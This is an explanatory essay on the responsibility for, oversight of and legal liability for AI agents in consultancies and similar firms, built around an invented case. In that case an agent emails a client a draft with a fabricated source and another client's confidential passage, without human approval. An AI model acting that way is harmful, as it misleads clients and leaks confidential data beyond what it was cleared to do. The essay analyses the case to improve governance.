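# Responsibility for setting and overseeing the limits of AI agents in knowledge organisations

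## What are an agent's limits, and what makes knowledge organisations a special case?

Consultancies, law firms, universities, publishers and newsrooms are knowledge organisations because their main product is expert judgement or information that other people rely on. Many now let AI agents do part of the work, such as searching for sources, drafting text, filing documents and sending messages. Deciding what an agent may do, watching it work and answering for the result are separate duties that can fall to different people, inside or outside the organisation. Philosophy, law, management and research on how people supervise machines all bear on how to divide these duties.

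### What an agent can do and what it decides

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans and takes actions over several steps, using tools, towards a goal someone gave it. There is no consensus on the definition, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for companies from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), though most agents can plan and act over multiple steps with some independence. Tools make the practical difference because they connect the model to other systems, such as a file store, a search engine or a mail server. With a mail tool, for example, an agent can send a bad letter that a chatbot without tools could only write.

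IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy, which people often confuse. The action-space is the range of actions the agent can take, which depends on its tools and what it is permitted to do with them. Autonomy is the extent to which the agent decides how to reach its goal without a person's instruction or approval.

An agent's autonomy and its action-space can change independently. For example, an agent might collect figures for a report under a written procedure: open the project folder, copy the figures and list them in a table. At first it can only read the folder. If it is then allowed to overwrite the files and post the table to an outside website, its action-space grows and a mistake can do more damage, but its autonomy is the same because the procedure still settles every step. Another agent might search the web, draft text and send email, with a person approving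 every message. If the organisation removes the approval step and tells the agent to "keep the client informed", the agent chooses what to send and when, so it has more autonomy with the same action-space. Autonomy depends on the agent's instructions and on how closely people are involved, which published scales divide into levels.

In moral philosophy, autonomy describes a person who acts on authentic thoughts and motivations of her own. In computing, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), it tends to mean that a system can perform complex tasks for long periods without a human in the loop. High autonomy in the computing sense does not make it sensible to blame an agent.

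A limit is a restriction on what an agent may read, change, send, spend or decide. An agent's boundary is the full set of its limits. Some limits shrink the action-space. For example, if the IT team withdraws write access to a folder, the agent can no longer alter its contents. Others reduce autonomy, such as an approval checkpoint, where the agent must wait for a person's consent before continuing. A plain-language instruction such as "do not email clients" is a weaker limit because the mail tool stays connected, so the limit holds only if the model follows the instruction.

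### An invented case

In this invented case, a policy consultancy with 200 staff runs an agent that can read client files, search the web, draft reports and email clients. The agent sends a client a draft report that cites a source that does not exist and contains a passage from another client's confidential file.

Several people had a part in this. The managing partner approved the use of agents in the firm. The practice lead, who runs the team that was writing the report, brought the agent into its work. The IT team connected the agent to the file store and the mail system. The security lead oversees the protection of client data. The analyst gave the agent its task that day. Nobody had written down whether the agent might email a client before a person had read the message. The firm is the deployer, meaning the organisation that puts an agent to work under its own authority. The outside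 companies that provide the model and the tools are its suppliers.

Neither error is unique to agents. IMDA lists hallucination (the confident invention of facts) and data leakage among the risks that agents inherit from the language models inside them. A tighter boundary, giving the agent access only to the files of the client it was working for, would have stopped it from copying the passage but not from inventing the source. With an approval checkpoint before each email, a person would have seen both errors before they were sent, but would still have had to notice them.

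### Responsible in which sense?

People who ask who was responsible for the email may want to know different things. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished four senses of "responsible" and, as *Hart on Responsibility* recounts, introduced them with a story about a drunken sea captain in which the word keeps changing its meaning. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) adapted Hart's list to AI systems in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*. They begin with causal responsibility, which requires only that an actor was a necessary element in a set of conditions that together were sufficient for the event. The agent, the analyst who set the task and the IT team that connected the mail system all meet this test, so causation alone does little to narrow down who was responsible.

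Role responsibility is the duty to see to something that comes with a position. In the Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI, as described in *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper on military teams, the question is whose duty it was, or is, to do something about a situation. The duty exists before anything goes wrong. Cane (2016), in *Role Responsibility*, argues that in public institutions it rests on authority and power rather than physical and mental capacity. If the argument also holds for private firms, a managing partner who cannot read a table of permissions still has a duty to make sure that someone competent has set them.

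A role can also be badly defined. Porter and colleagues propose that a role responsibility should be clear, suited to its context, achievable with the person's abilities and support, and free of conflict with their other duties. Suppose the consultancy had told the analyst to "check everything the agent sends" while the agent could send email unprompted. The analyst would have had a duty they could not perform.

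Liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty. Having a role is not enough to make someone liable. Porter and colleagues list four conditions for negligence in common-law countries: the actor owed the claimant a duty of care, the actor breached that duty, the breach caused the harm, and the harm fell within the scope of the duty. Under contract law, generally only the parties to a contract owe each other duties under it. If the consultancy's contract with the second client promises confidentiality, the client's claim for breach of contract is against the consultancy, not the analyst.

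Blame is a moral response that may follow the judgement that a person is "morally responsible for behavior that is wrong or bad", in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*. Porter and colleagues hold that a person deserves blame only if she was a cause of the outcome, could have chosen otherwise, could reasonably have foreseen the consequences, and fell short of a moral duty or an expected standard of care. An analyst who did not know that the agent could open other clients' files does not meet the foresight condition for the leak. But she is the person nearest to the event, and Porter and colleagues warn that the nearest human operator tends to take the blame for failures that began further up.

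So the firm may owe compensation where no individual deserves blame, and a practice lead may have had the relevant duty and done everything it reasonably required. This scheme treats the agent only as a cause and a performer of tasks. Porter and colleagues treat AI systems as neither legal persons nor moral agents, so on their view the systems have no duties or liability. Some philosophers conclude that nobody may be responsible for certain harms.

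### Accountability as a relation

Accountability is the duty to explain and justify conduct to someone who can question it and impose consequences. This idea comes mainly from Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum can be a superior, a court, an auditor, a journalist or anyone else who can call the actor to account.

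The relationship has three stages. First, the actor tells the forum what happened and, after a failure, explains and justifies it. The forum then asks questions and tests the answers. Finally, the forum passes judgement, and the actor may face consequences. In the consultancy's case, the practice lead might tell the client how the false source got into the draft, and the client might ask who had read the draft and then end the contract. Scholars have disputed whether the last stage belongs in the definition. Bovens includes it because the possibility of consequences, even if nobody imposes them, distinguishes being held to account from merely supplying information. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because ombudsmen often secure redress without formal power to punish, and because a forum can also approve and reward.

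Bovens distinguishes accountability from transparency and from control in general, and both distinctions matter for agents. Transparency is not enough for accountability because it need not involve scrutiny by any particular forum. A complete log of an agent's actions can inform an account, but somebody must still give that account and somebody must be able to demand it. Control steers conduct in advance through orders, directives and incentives, whereas accountability concerns past conduct. Setting an agent's limits is a form of control. A firm may set them carefully and still have nobody who must explain them afterwards, or it may hold a manager accountable for limits that the manager never had the power to change.

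Bovens wrote about public bodies, the European Union's above all, but two of his problems fit a private firm closely. The "problem of many eyes" arises when several forums judge one actor by different criteria. The consultancy may have to satisfy a client who cares about the quality of the report, a court that cares about the contract, and a regulator that cares about the data. The "problem of many hands" arises when so many people contributed that an outsider cannot tell who did what. Bovens describes four ways round it:

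- Corporate: the forum holds the organisation itself to account.
- Hierarchical: the person at the top answers to the outside world and then questions subordinates down the chain of command.
- Collective: any member may have to answer for the whole, which Bovens thinks suitable only in special circumstances, such as small collegiate bodies.
- Individual: each person answers in proportion to his or her own contribution.

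Bovens considers individual accountability the most morally adequate form, but it requires knowing who contributed what. The client cannot see this from outside the consultancy, so it will probably hold the firm accountable first.

Liability and accountability also differ in whom they cover. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argued that a search for liability can end once there is someone to blame and to pay, excusing everyone else, while accountability extends to all who had a part in the outcome. By her standard, the consultancy would still have most of its accounting for the outcome to do after a settlement with the two clients.

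Other writers may not use "accountability" in this way. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review by Marcel Kaba of 217 articles on the accountability of non-governmental organisations, which found 113 distinct conceptualisations. Lindberg counted well over 100 subtypes and usages in a wider literature, and criticised the actor-and-forum wording for renaming an old idea and blurring the difference between accountability and other constraints on power. *Two Concepts of Accountability* (Bovens, 2010) traces much of the confusion to the word's use for both a virtue, which people praise in officials, and a mechanism through which a forum can call officials to account. In business management, a RACI matrix shows who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed for each activity, and the accountable person is the only one with yes-or-no authority over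 it.

The count of 113 overstates the disorder somewhat, since Cranefield and Oren also report a "minimal consensus" that accountability is relational, retrospective and concerned with answerability. The mechanism version also has a practical advantage, because an organisation can check whether a forum exists, what it may ask and what it can do about the answers. Cranefield and Oren go further than Bovens and ask how software agents could give accounts and demand them from one another. Their fictional earthquake-relief scenario is designed to show what accountable machines could do, but a person still has to explain an order. A human operator questions robots about a late delivery and changes their rules. Later the operator's supervisor investigates a failure of the mapping drones and finds that the operator had cut maintenance without consulting a technician.

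### Why the errors are harder to catch

When an agent that pays invoices sends money to the wrong account, a bookkeeper can find the discrepancy without knowing anything about the goods. The faults in the consultancy's draft produce no such discrepancy. An invented source can have plausible authors, a journal and a year, so a reader must look it up or know the field well enough to doubt it. The leaked passage reads like any other paragraph, and a reader can recognise it only by knowing the other client's file, which the people working on the draft may have no right to open.

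Checking an agent's work takes expertise, often nearly as much as doing the work, which reduces the saving from using the agent. If junior staff stop doing the tasks from which they would have learned to check, the organisation may later have too few people who can. IMDA advises organisations to train employees in oversight while maintaining their "tradecraft and foundational skills".

The draft also goes out under the consultancy's name. A client who has had ten sound reports from the consultancy has reason to trust the eleventh, and may quote it to a minister without opening any of the references. People who never dealt with the consultancy can then rely on the false source.

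Experts in knowledge organisations also have discretion. A practice lead hires analysts for their judgement, and much of their work follows no written procedure. According to IMDA, a detailed procedure is one of the things that limit an agent's autonomy, so an organisation that has never written down its methods will be tempted to give the agent a goal and let it decide how to reach it. Discretion also complicates supervision from above. Bovens observes that accountability in most public organisations follows the chain of command, but that professional accountability is an exception. Peers judge a doctor's individual performance, for example, against the standards of the profession. An agent has no such peers and no licence to lose, so a professional body can oversee its work only through the person who used the agent or signed the result.

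Hospitals and banks share some of these features, so knowledge organisations differ from them only in degree. This claim is based on reasoning about the work, not on a measured comparison of error rates across sectors. In the consultancy, all of these features affect the same email. Who is accountable to the two clients for what the agent did? Who should have set the limit that would have kept the confidential file out of the draft, or stopped the draft from reaching the client? Who should have been watching when the email went out?

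## Can it happen that nobody is responsible for what an agent does?

Nobody may deserve blame for a particular mistake by an AI agent, but it is much harder to find a case in which nobody had a duty to prevent the mistake and nobody has to answer for it afterwards. Philosophers were arguing about such "responsibility gaps" long before agents built on language models existed, and they have often meant different things by "responsible". The consultancy's email, which contained an invented source and a passage from another client's file, is a useful test of the original argument.

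### Matthias's argument

The argument goes back to Andreas Matthias's 2004 paper *The responsibility gap*, which compares ordinary machines with machines that learn. With an ordinary machine, responsibility follows control. The operator can learn from the manual how the machine will behave, so she is responsible for what it does as long as it behaves that way, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does not. For example, someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, unless the candle exploded, in which case the manufacturer is.

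Matthias argues that learning machines break this arrangement. His reasoning has three steps:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between suitable alternatives.
2. Nobody can predict or control what a learning machine will do in a given situation, because its behaviour depends on what it has learned and not only on what someone programmed.
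3. Therefore nobody is responsible for what it does, and it would be unjust to hold someone responsible anyway.

One of his examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the minimum in the long run, but could not have predicted this wait. The error is also not a defect in the usual sense, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to try some things that turn out badly.

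According to Matthias, makers lose control of their systems gradually. A programmer who writes every instruction can inspect the program and correct it. A neural network stores what it has learned as a large set of numerical weights that people cannot read directly, so they have to infer its behaviour from tests. If the network goes on learning in use, the test results go out of date. Agents reduce control further because they act out of their maker's sight, and the maker may learn of a fault too late to intervene.

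Matthias thinks it is unrealistic for society to refuse to use such machines, because tasks such as traffic control and medical diagnosis are too complex for simpler programs. For most of the paper he treats moral and legal responsibility together. This makes his conclusion broader than his premises allow, since some forms of legal liability require neither fault nor foresight.

### The premises and the email

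The first premise is plausible for blame, since it resembles the conditions of choice and foresight that Porter and colleagues set for blaming anyone. But it is not plausible for role responsibility, because the security lead had a duty to protect client data whether or not she could have predicted that this passage would reach that client.

The second premise is only partly true of the email. Nobody at the consultancy knew that the agent would invent that source or copy that passage. But anyone who had read about language models knew that they invent facts, and anyone who had looked at the permissions could have seen that the agent could copy text from one client's file into another client's report. Control was also partial. Nobody chose the agent's words, but the IT team could have narrowed its access to files, and the practice lead could have insisted on reading each email first.

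The consultancy's agent may not be a learning machine in Matthias's strongest sense, because a language model's weights usually stay fixed while people use it. Its output is hard to predict because the model is large and the agent keeps processing new files and web pages. Matthias's points about unreadable weights and distance still apply, but his point about a machine that changes with every use mostly does not.

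Matthias considered the simplest remedy, having an expert check the machine's work, and rejected it in a footnote about a system that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a pathologist. He wrote that if every machine could have an expert to watch it, nobody would need the machine. But a consultancy has many experts and uses an agent to save their time, and a person decides whether to spend some of that time on checking.

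### Does foresight of the general risk count?

Critics of the second premise can object that people need to foresee only the kind of error, not the particular instance. Matthias anticipated this objection and replied that someone may know that 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, but such a statistic does not guarantee against error and so does not settle who is responsible.

People can be responsible for harm that they could not have predicted in detail. A restaurant that leaves chicken out overnight is to blame if diners get food poisoning, even though the cook could not have predicted which ones would fall ill. Blame ordinarily requires that a reasonable person would have seen the danger and taken precautions. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) also denies that unpredictability alone excuses manufacturers and operators. But he thinks responsibility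 gaps are still possible, because a system may cause harm even when everyone involved has been diligent.

Responsibility is difficult to assign when an agent makes an unfamiliar kind of error. Suppose the consultancy had restricted the agent to one client's folder, and the agent had found the confidential passage on a public web page where a careless contractor had posted it. A firm that had taken the obvious precautions could reasonably say that it did not foresee this.

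### Blame for the decision to delegate

Another way to answer Matthias is to trace responsibility back to an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it hits someone, but he is responsible because he chose to drink knowing that he would drive. Philosophers call this tracing. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) extends it to cases with several people and a machine. The paper also gives the example of someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. Although she cannot predict the result, she cannot blame the coin, because she chose to rely on it.

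Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, apply the same reasoning to managers. If a car company's manager puts a vehicle on public roads knowing that nobody can predict its behaviour well enough, others can legitimately blame the manager for that decision. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci find it more controversial to blame the technology's developers, because developers have less power over such decisions.

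At the consultancy, the practice lead brought in an agent that could email clients without deciding whether a person had to read the emails first. If she knew that agents make things up, she can be blamed for that omission, even though she could not have predicted this particular false source. If IT had told her that the agent could only save drafts, she has a good excuse, and the next question is whether IT is to blame.

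A careful decision to delegate can still end badly. The philosophers Simpson and Müller, as discussed by Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, compare such cases with a bridge that collapses although its builders took every reasonable precaution. Nobody is culpable, and they think this is acceptable if the technology reduces risk overall, minimises the risk to each person, and fails as rarely as is technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci accept that some gaps in blame are tolerable, but object that Simpson and Müller assume an agreed standard of reasonable care, which is in dispute for AI. They also worry that a standard of technical feasibility leaves the decision to engineers, and point out that courts have moved away from relying only on doctors to define medical negligence. The consultancy has the same problem, because the client who receives the affected report might not accept an error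 rate of one false source in every 200 reports, even if the IT team sincerely does.

### Many hands

Even a complete record of what happened at the consultancy might not show that any one person was to blame. The managing partner approved agents in general and left the details to others. The practice lead asked for an agent that could read client files and assumed that IT would restrict it to one client at a time. IT provided exactly what the practice lead asked for. The security lead reviewed the file store before anyone connected the mail system. The analyst assumed that someone would read the draft before it went out. Each was a small lapse or an honest mistake, and none would have sent the passage to the wrong client on its own.

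The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980. Bovens's outsider cannot tell who did what, but the problem can remain even for someone who knows everything, because each person may have done too little, or known too little, to deserve blame that matches the harm. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci stress that bureaucracies and companies produced such gaps in responsibility well before AI. AI makes the gaps worse by adding participants, such as model developers and data suppliers, and by making it harder for any one person to understand the whole.

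They give several reasons to worry when nobody is responsible. People who can always produce a legitimate excuse have less incentive to be careful. Victims are less likely to get compensation and, with no proper target for their anger, may look for a scapegoat.

Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, goes further and argues that the responsibility gap in AI is only a matter of many hands and collective agency. The email mostly supports him, since every excuse above is about who told whom what. But if a temporary assistant had pasted in the passage and sent the draft, knowing that the file was confidential, the assistant would have been to blame, even though the others would have had the same excuses. When an agent does this instead, there is no assistant to carry most of the blame, as a person in that role normally would.

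List uses the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's definition of a responsibility gap. A gap exists when something that can act but cannot bear responsibility takes an action, nobody else is fully responsible for it, and a human who did the same thing would be fully responsible.

### Can the firm itself be responsible?

List's partial answer is to treat some organisations as agents in their own right. His example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppy safety procedures throughout the company, but the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. If the company itself could bear responsibility, there might have been no shortfall.

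List argues that social scientists cannot explain what firms and states do without attributing goals and beliefs to them, and that this is a good provisional reason to think the goals and beliefs are real. On this view, saying that a company decided something need not be a figure of speech. A crowd of pedestrians does not qualify as an agent, because treating it as one does not help explain what it does.

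Formal results also show that an organisation's view can differ from its members' views on the same question. Suppose three partners will approve an agent only if it is accurate enough, client data is safe, and staff can check its work. The first partner doubts the accuracy, the second doubts the data protection, and the third doubts that staff can check the work. They vote on each condition separately, and each condition passes two to one, so the firm approves the agent. Yet each partner believes that it fails one of the conditions and should be rejected. It would be odd to say that the decision was just the sum of what the partners wanted.

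For an organisation to bear responsibility, List requires that it can judge whether its choices are right or wrong and act on that judgement, that it has the information it needs or reasonable access to it, and that it has control over the choice. The consultancy probably meets all three conditions. It has partners' meetings where people can object to a plan, and it can change an agent's permissions at any time. No single employee knew both what the agent could open and that it could email clients unsupervised, but the firm could have put those facts together with one meeting, so the ignorance that excuses each employee may not excuse the firm.

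Individuals can still be responsible alongside the organisation. List names three relevant roles: carrying out the action knowingly and willingly, authorising it, and designing the organisation or system that made it possible. The managing partner authorised the use of agents, and the practice lead and IT designed the arrangement. The analyst comes closest to carrying out the action, but she did not knowingly send anything to the client.

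Companies have "no soul to blame and no body to kick", a phrase that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci quote, and a rich company can treat a fine as a running cost. Blaming the firm gives the clients someone to demand an answer and payment from, but it does not by itself change what the practice lead does next time.

List also thinks that AI systems could one day bear responsibility themselves, if they met the same three conditions. Until then, he would allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if someone had agreed in advance to take on liability for them. Da Silva (2022), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, objects that requiring moral AI is too onerous, and that agreements to transfer liability fill a gap only by relying on rules for group responsibility that are already justified on other grounds. The disagreement has little practical effect for a consultancy in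 2026, because nobody can usefully punish its AI agent and both positions place responsibility on people and organisations.

### Four gaps, and some doubts about all of them

Matthias's argument is about blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the gap in blame is one of four responsibility gaps, each with its own causes. The table sets out all four, with an illustration from the consultancy.

| Gap | What is missing | How it could arise from the email |
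|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for the wrong | Everyone involved has a reasonable excuse |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their reasons and actions to one another | The practice lead cannot tell the client why the passage was in the draft |
| Public accountability | Public officials who can explain their decisions to a public forum | A ministry acts on the report and cannot say what evidence supported it |
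| Active responsibility | People who know their duties to prevent harm and are able and motivated to fulfil them | Nobody thinks it is their job to decide whether the agent may email clients |

The distinction matters because a remedy for one gap may leave another open. Software that explains the agent's output might help the practice lead give the client an account after the event, but it would not have given anyone the duty or the power to stop the email. Compensating the clients without proof of fault would help them but leave the consultancy's staff as unclear about their duties as before. In the consultancy, the fourth gap opened first, and the other three might never have opened if someone had known that it was their job to decide about emails to clients.

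Others doubt that there is a gap at all, or that it matters. Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, sorts writers into those who doubt that the gaps exist, those who accept them without much concern, and those who are concerned. Tigard, one of the doubters, argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that moral responsibility is a dynamic and flexible process that can take in new technology. According to Champagne's *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, Peter Königs accepts that autonomous robots create gaps but denies that anyone needs to be troubled by them, though he is sometimes grouped with those who deny the gaps exist. Champagne finds this position incoherent, much like believing in calamities that bother nobody. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, thinks that some gaps are even welcome.

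A 2025 paper, *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, argues that the concept itself is part of the problem and proposes replacing "responsibility gap" with two narrower ideas, one about missing knowledge and one about misplaced control. The email case involves both. It may be unclear who knew about the permissions, though an investigation can settle that. The person closest to the agent may also have had no power over it, and an investigation cannot correct this.

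Tigard is right that people can adapt their practices, and the consultancy could start tomorrow by giving someone the job of approving emails. His reply is weaker on what happened last week, because being given that job after the event does not make someone blameworthy for it. Königs's position, as Champagne reports it, is more persuasive for blame than for the other forms of responsibility. A client may accept that nobody was wicked or careless and still want an explanation and a correction. Cranefield and Oren list several remedies that do not depend on a culprit, including correcting the error, paying compensation, and changing procedures to prevent a repeat.

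### When blame lands on the nearest person

Flexible practices can also assign responsibility wrongly, for example by blaming the nearest operator, as Porter and colleagues warn. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that operator's position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, a human operator with little real control absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisation behind it. Elish developed the idea from histories of accidents with automated systems, so it describes something that can happen but does not measure how often it does.

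Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a crash that fits the pattern. An Uber test car was driving itself with a human operator on board when its sensing system failed and it killed a pedestrian. They criticise the legal process for relying on a narrow notion of control, which drew attention to the operator. A wider investigation would also have to examine what the company and the regulators had decided before the car reached the road.

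At the consultancy, the analyst is in the crumple zone. Her name is on the task, and "the analyst failed to check the draft" is a short explanation a client will understand. Blaming her also spares the managing partner an awkward conversation about who approved the agent's access to every client's files. But she could not have checked an email the agent sent without asking her, and she did not know about the access. If the firm disciplines her and changes nothing else, the next analyst will work with an agent that has the same permissions.

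Responsibility gaps, in which nobody takes the blame, and moral crumple zones, in which somebody takes too much, can both arise when knowledge, power and closeness to the work are split between different people. An organisation can respond by finding someone to blame, or by rearranging the work so that at least one person has enough knowledge and power to be held responsible fairly.

### Meaningful human control

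The best-known proposal for doing this comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. Campaigners and governments agreed that people should keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force, but had no detailed account of what the phrase meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tried to give one that would also work for civilian systems.

They first reject the idea that having a human present is enough. A person may be "in the loop" but have no influence over the part of the process that matters most, or lack the information to do more than press a button when a light goes on. A person can also have real influence without understanding what the system can do. The analyst was in the loop in that she started the task, but this gave her almost no control over the email.

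Their own account adapts a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza. On that theory, a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Someone acting under a powerful drug fails the first test, and someone who has been brainwashed fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of the process by which people act, and turn the two tests into conditions they call tracking and tracing.

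#### Tracking

A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts about the world. The test depends partly on how the system would have behaved in other circumstances. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies perfectly. Most of its pictures of wolves had snow in the background, and the classifier had learned to detect snow. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf, so it was not tracking the animals, even though its answers had been right.

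In the email, the agent failed this test in two ways. It failed to respond to facts when it invented a source, writing a citation that looked right regardless of whether the publication existed. Even if most of its other citations were correct, that would be weak reassurance, for the same reason that the classifier's good record was. The agent also failed to respond to reasons when it leaked the passage. The consultancy had a strong reason to keep its clients' files apart, but this had no effect on what the agent copied.

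The condition can hold even if the agent does not understand confidentiality. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci explain that the whole arrangement of people and machines has to respond to the relevant reasons, so people can do the part that the machine cannot. If IT gives the agent only the files of the client it is working for, the firm's reason for separating clients' files takes effect through the permissions. A colleague who looks up every source before the email goes out can make the arrangement sensitive to whether the sources exist, but only if the colleague has time. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* notes more generally that involving a person guarantees little when the system works at a pace and scale far beyond human abilities.

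The condition doesn't specify whose reasons count. The practice lead may want drafts to reach clients quickly, the security lead may want every draft checked first, and the client may want both speed and secrecy. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people with different values can disagree about whether a system meets the condition, and that a system can be under meaningful human control and still serve bad ends. They don't say how reliable the tracking has to be, beyond suggesting a reasonable threshold for the purpose.

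#### Tracing

In Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's version of the tracing condition, it must be possible to find at least one person in the chain of design, development and use who meets two requirements. She must know enough about what the system can and cannot do. She must also understand that others may rightly hold her responsible for its behaviour, and be capable of living up to that role.

The consultancy fails this condition because no single person meets both requirements. The failure is easy to miss because someone in the firm meets each one. The managing partner knows that he answers to clients but does not know what the agent can open. The IT team knows exactly what the agent can open but does not think of itself as answering to clients. The security lead knows about the files but may not know about the mail tool. The analyst does not know what the agent can do, and had no warning that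 she might have to answer for an email.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use an example from aviation to suggest how to repair this. A collision-avoidance system can steer an aircraft in an emergency faster than a pilot can think. So before relying on the system, the pilot must check, or have someone check for him, that it will allow him to do what he ought to do. If he neglects this and later cannot prevent a collision, the responsibility traces back to him. But he also relies on engineers, mechanics and inspectors, and if they fail in their part through no fault of his, the responsibility traces back to them. Designers must not make such checks impossible.

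In the consultancy, the practice lead is the natural person to make that check because she decided to use the agent for her team's work. Before the first report, she could have asked IT for a list of what the agent could read and send, and asked whether the analyst would see a draft before the client did. With those answers, she would have known enough to be fairly held responsible for letting the agent run. If the supplier's platform had hidden which files the agent was reading, she could not have made the check properly. She would then have had to refuse to use the agent on confidential work or knowingly accept the risk, and the supplier would be partly responsible for any leak.

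## What does the law ask of an organisation that puts an agent to work?

An AI agent is not a legal person, so nobody can sue, fine or imprison it, and any claim over harm it causes has to be against a person or a company. US courts and regulators will generally look to the people and organisations behind the agent for accountability, according to *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026), a guide for companies by the law firm Baker McKenzie. Few US laws mention AI agents, so most US disputes will depend on older rules about contracts, negligence, defective products and computer misuse. The European Union has a dedicated AI law, but its strictest duties cover only some uses and do not apply until December 2027.

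### Liability for something that has no mind

Matthias thought it unjust to hold anyone responsible for what a learning machine does, because nobody could predict or control it. Courts already face a similar difficulty with companies, which have no minds but can still break promises and commit fraud. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) discusses a white paper by Daniel Gervais, a law professor, and John Nay, a fellow at Stanford's Center for Legal Informatics. Gervais and Nay separate status (whether something is a legal person) from attribution (how the law assigns intent and responsibility for conduct). Attribution doesn't require status, so a court can treat the email as the consultancy's act without deciding whether the agent is a person or intended anything.

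Some legal rules do require intent. For these, Gervais and Nay propose that courts consider five factors: how far the system went beyond human direction, whether it kept pursuing its goal despite obstacles, whether its design invited people to rely on it, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and where it was deployed. Lee and colleagues point out that this is not yet an established legal test.

A client could try to hold the consultancy liable in two ways. One is to argue that the agent's act was the firm's act, so the firm itself sent the email and disclosed the passage. The other is to argue that people at the firm were careless, such as the practice lead, who let an agent email clients without an approval checkpoint. This second argument needs no special theory about AI because the careless person is human. Under the rule of vicarious liability, an employer is usually liable for wrongs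 its employees commit in the course of their work.

### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal combined both ideas in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt was booking a flight to his grandmother's funeral when the chatbot on the airline's website told him he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after travelling. Another page of the website said he could not. Air Canada refused the refund, and the tribunal awarded him C$650.88 in damages (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*).

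Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a lawyer's commentary on the decision, explains that Moffatt had to show the usual elements of negligence, and also that the airline's statement was inaccurate and that he had reasonably relied on it. The tribunal understood Air Canada to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It treated the chatbot as part of the website and held the airline responsible for everything on the site. It also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another.

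The consultancy would also struggle to argue that its client should have looked up the references. A client pays for a report partly to avoid doing that research, although a court might expect more checking from a ministry with its own analysts than from a bereaved traveller.

Companies cannot safely read the Air Canada decision as a general rule about AI agents. Lee and colleagues note that it is not binding in the United States, and the airline gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. Sookman suggests that Air Canada might have tried to show, from the chatbot's training and testing, that the answer was wrong but not negligent. He later added a report that the chatbot did not use AI. If so, the decision only confirms older law about programmed computers.

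That older law was already unfavourable to companies. In *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972), a US appeals court held an insurer to a policy renewal that its computer had produced. The court reasoned that a computer operates only on what its programmers supply, which does not describe a language model that invents a source very well. But courts can reach the same result by a different argument. Sookman's own textbook, in a passage that a Canadian court adopted, traces the necessary intention to both the "programming and use of the computer". The consultancy chose to use its agent, even though it did not program the model.

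### Is the agent a tool or a representative?

In law, an agent is normally a person who acts on behalf of another, called the principal. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law by the American Law Institute, requires both to agree to the relationship. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that a language model cannot consent to anything. Powell explains in a law review article on legal personhood that the Restatement treats computer programs as mere instruments of the people using them.

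A company gains nothing from classifying an AI agent as a tool, according to *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a commentary by another law firm, Dickinson Wright. An employer can sometimes escape liability for an employee who goes off on "a frolic of his own", the traditional phrase for conduct unconnected with the job, but a company cannot use this defence for a tool.

Baker McKenzie nevertheless expects concepts from agency law to be useful. An agent has actual authority when the principal has permitted an act, expressly or by implication. It has apparent authority when the principal's words or conduct lead an outsider to reasonably believe the agent has permission. For an AI agent, evidence of authority would include its permissions, credentials and instructions, and what the organisation told outsiders about it.

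At the consultancy, nobody had decided whether the agent was allowed to email clients, so its actual authority is doubtful. But the message came through the firm's mail system, and a client would reasonably take it as the firm's. The result for the client is therefore the same whether a court treats the agent as a tool or borrows the rules about representatives. The results could differ if the agent accepted a contract from a seller who knew that the agent had no permission to buy.

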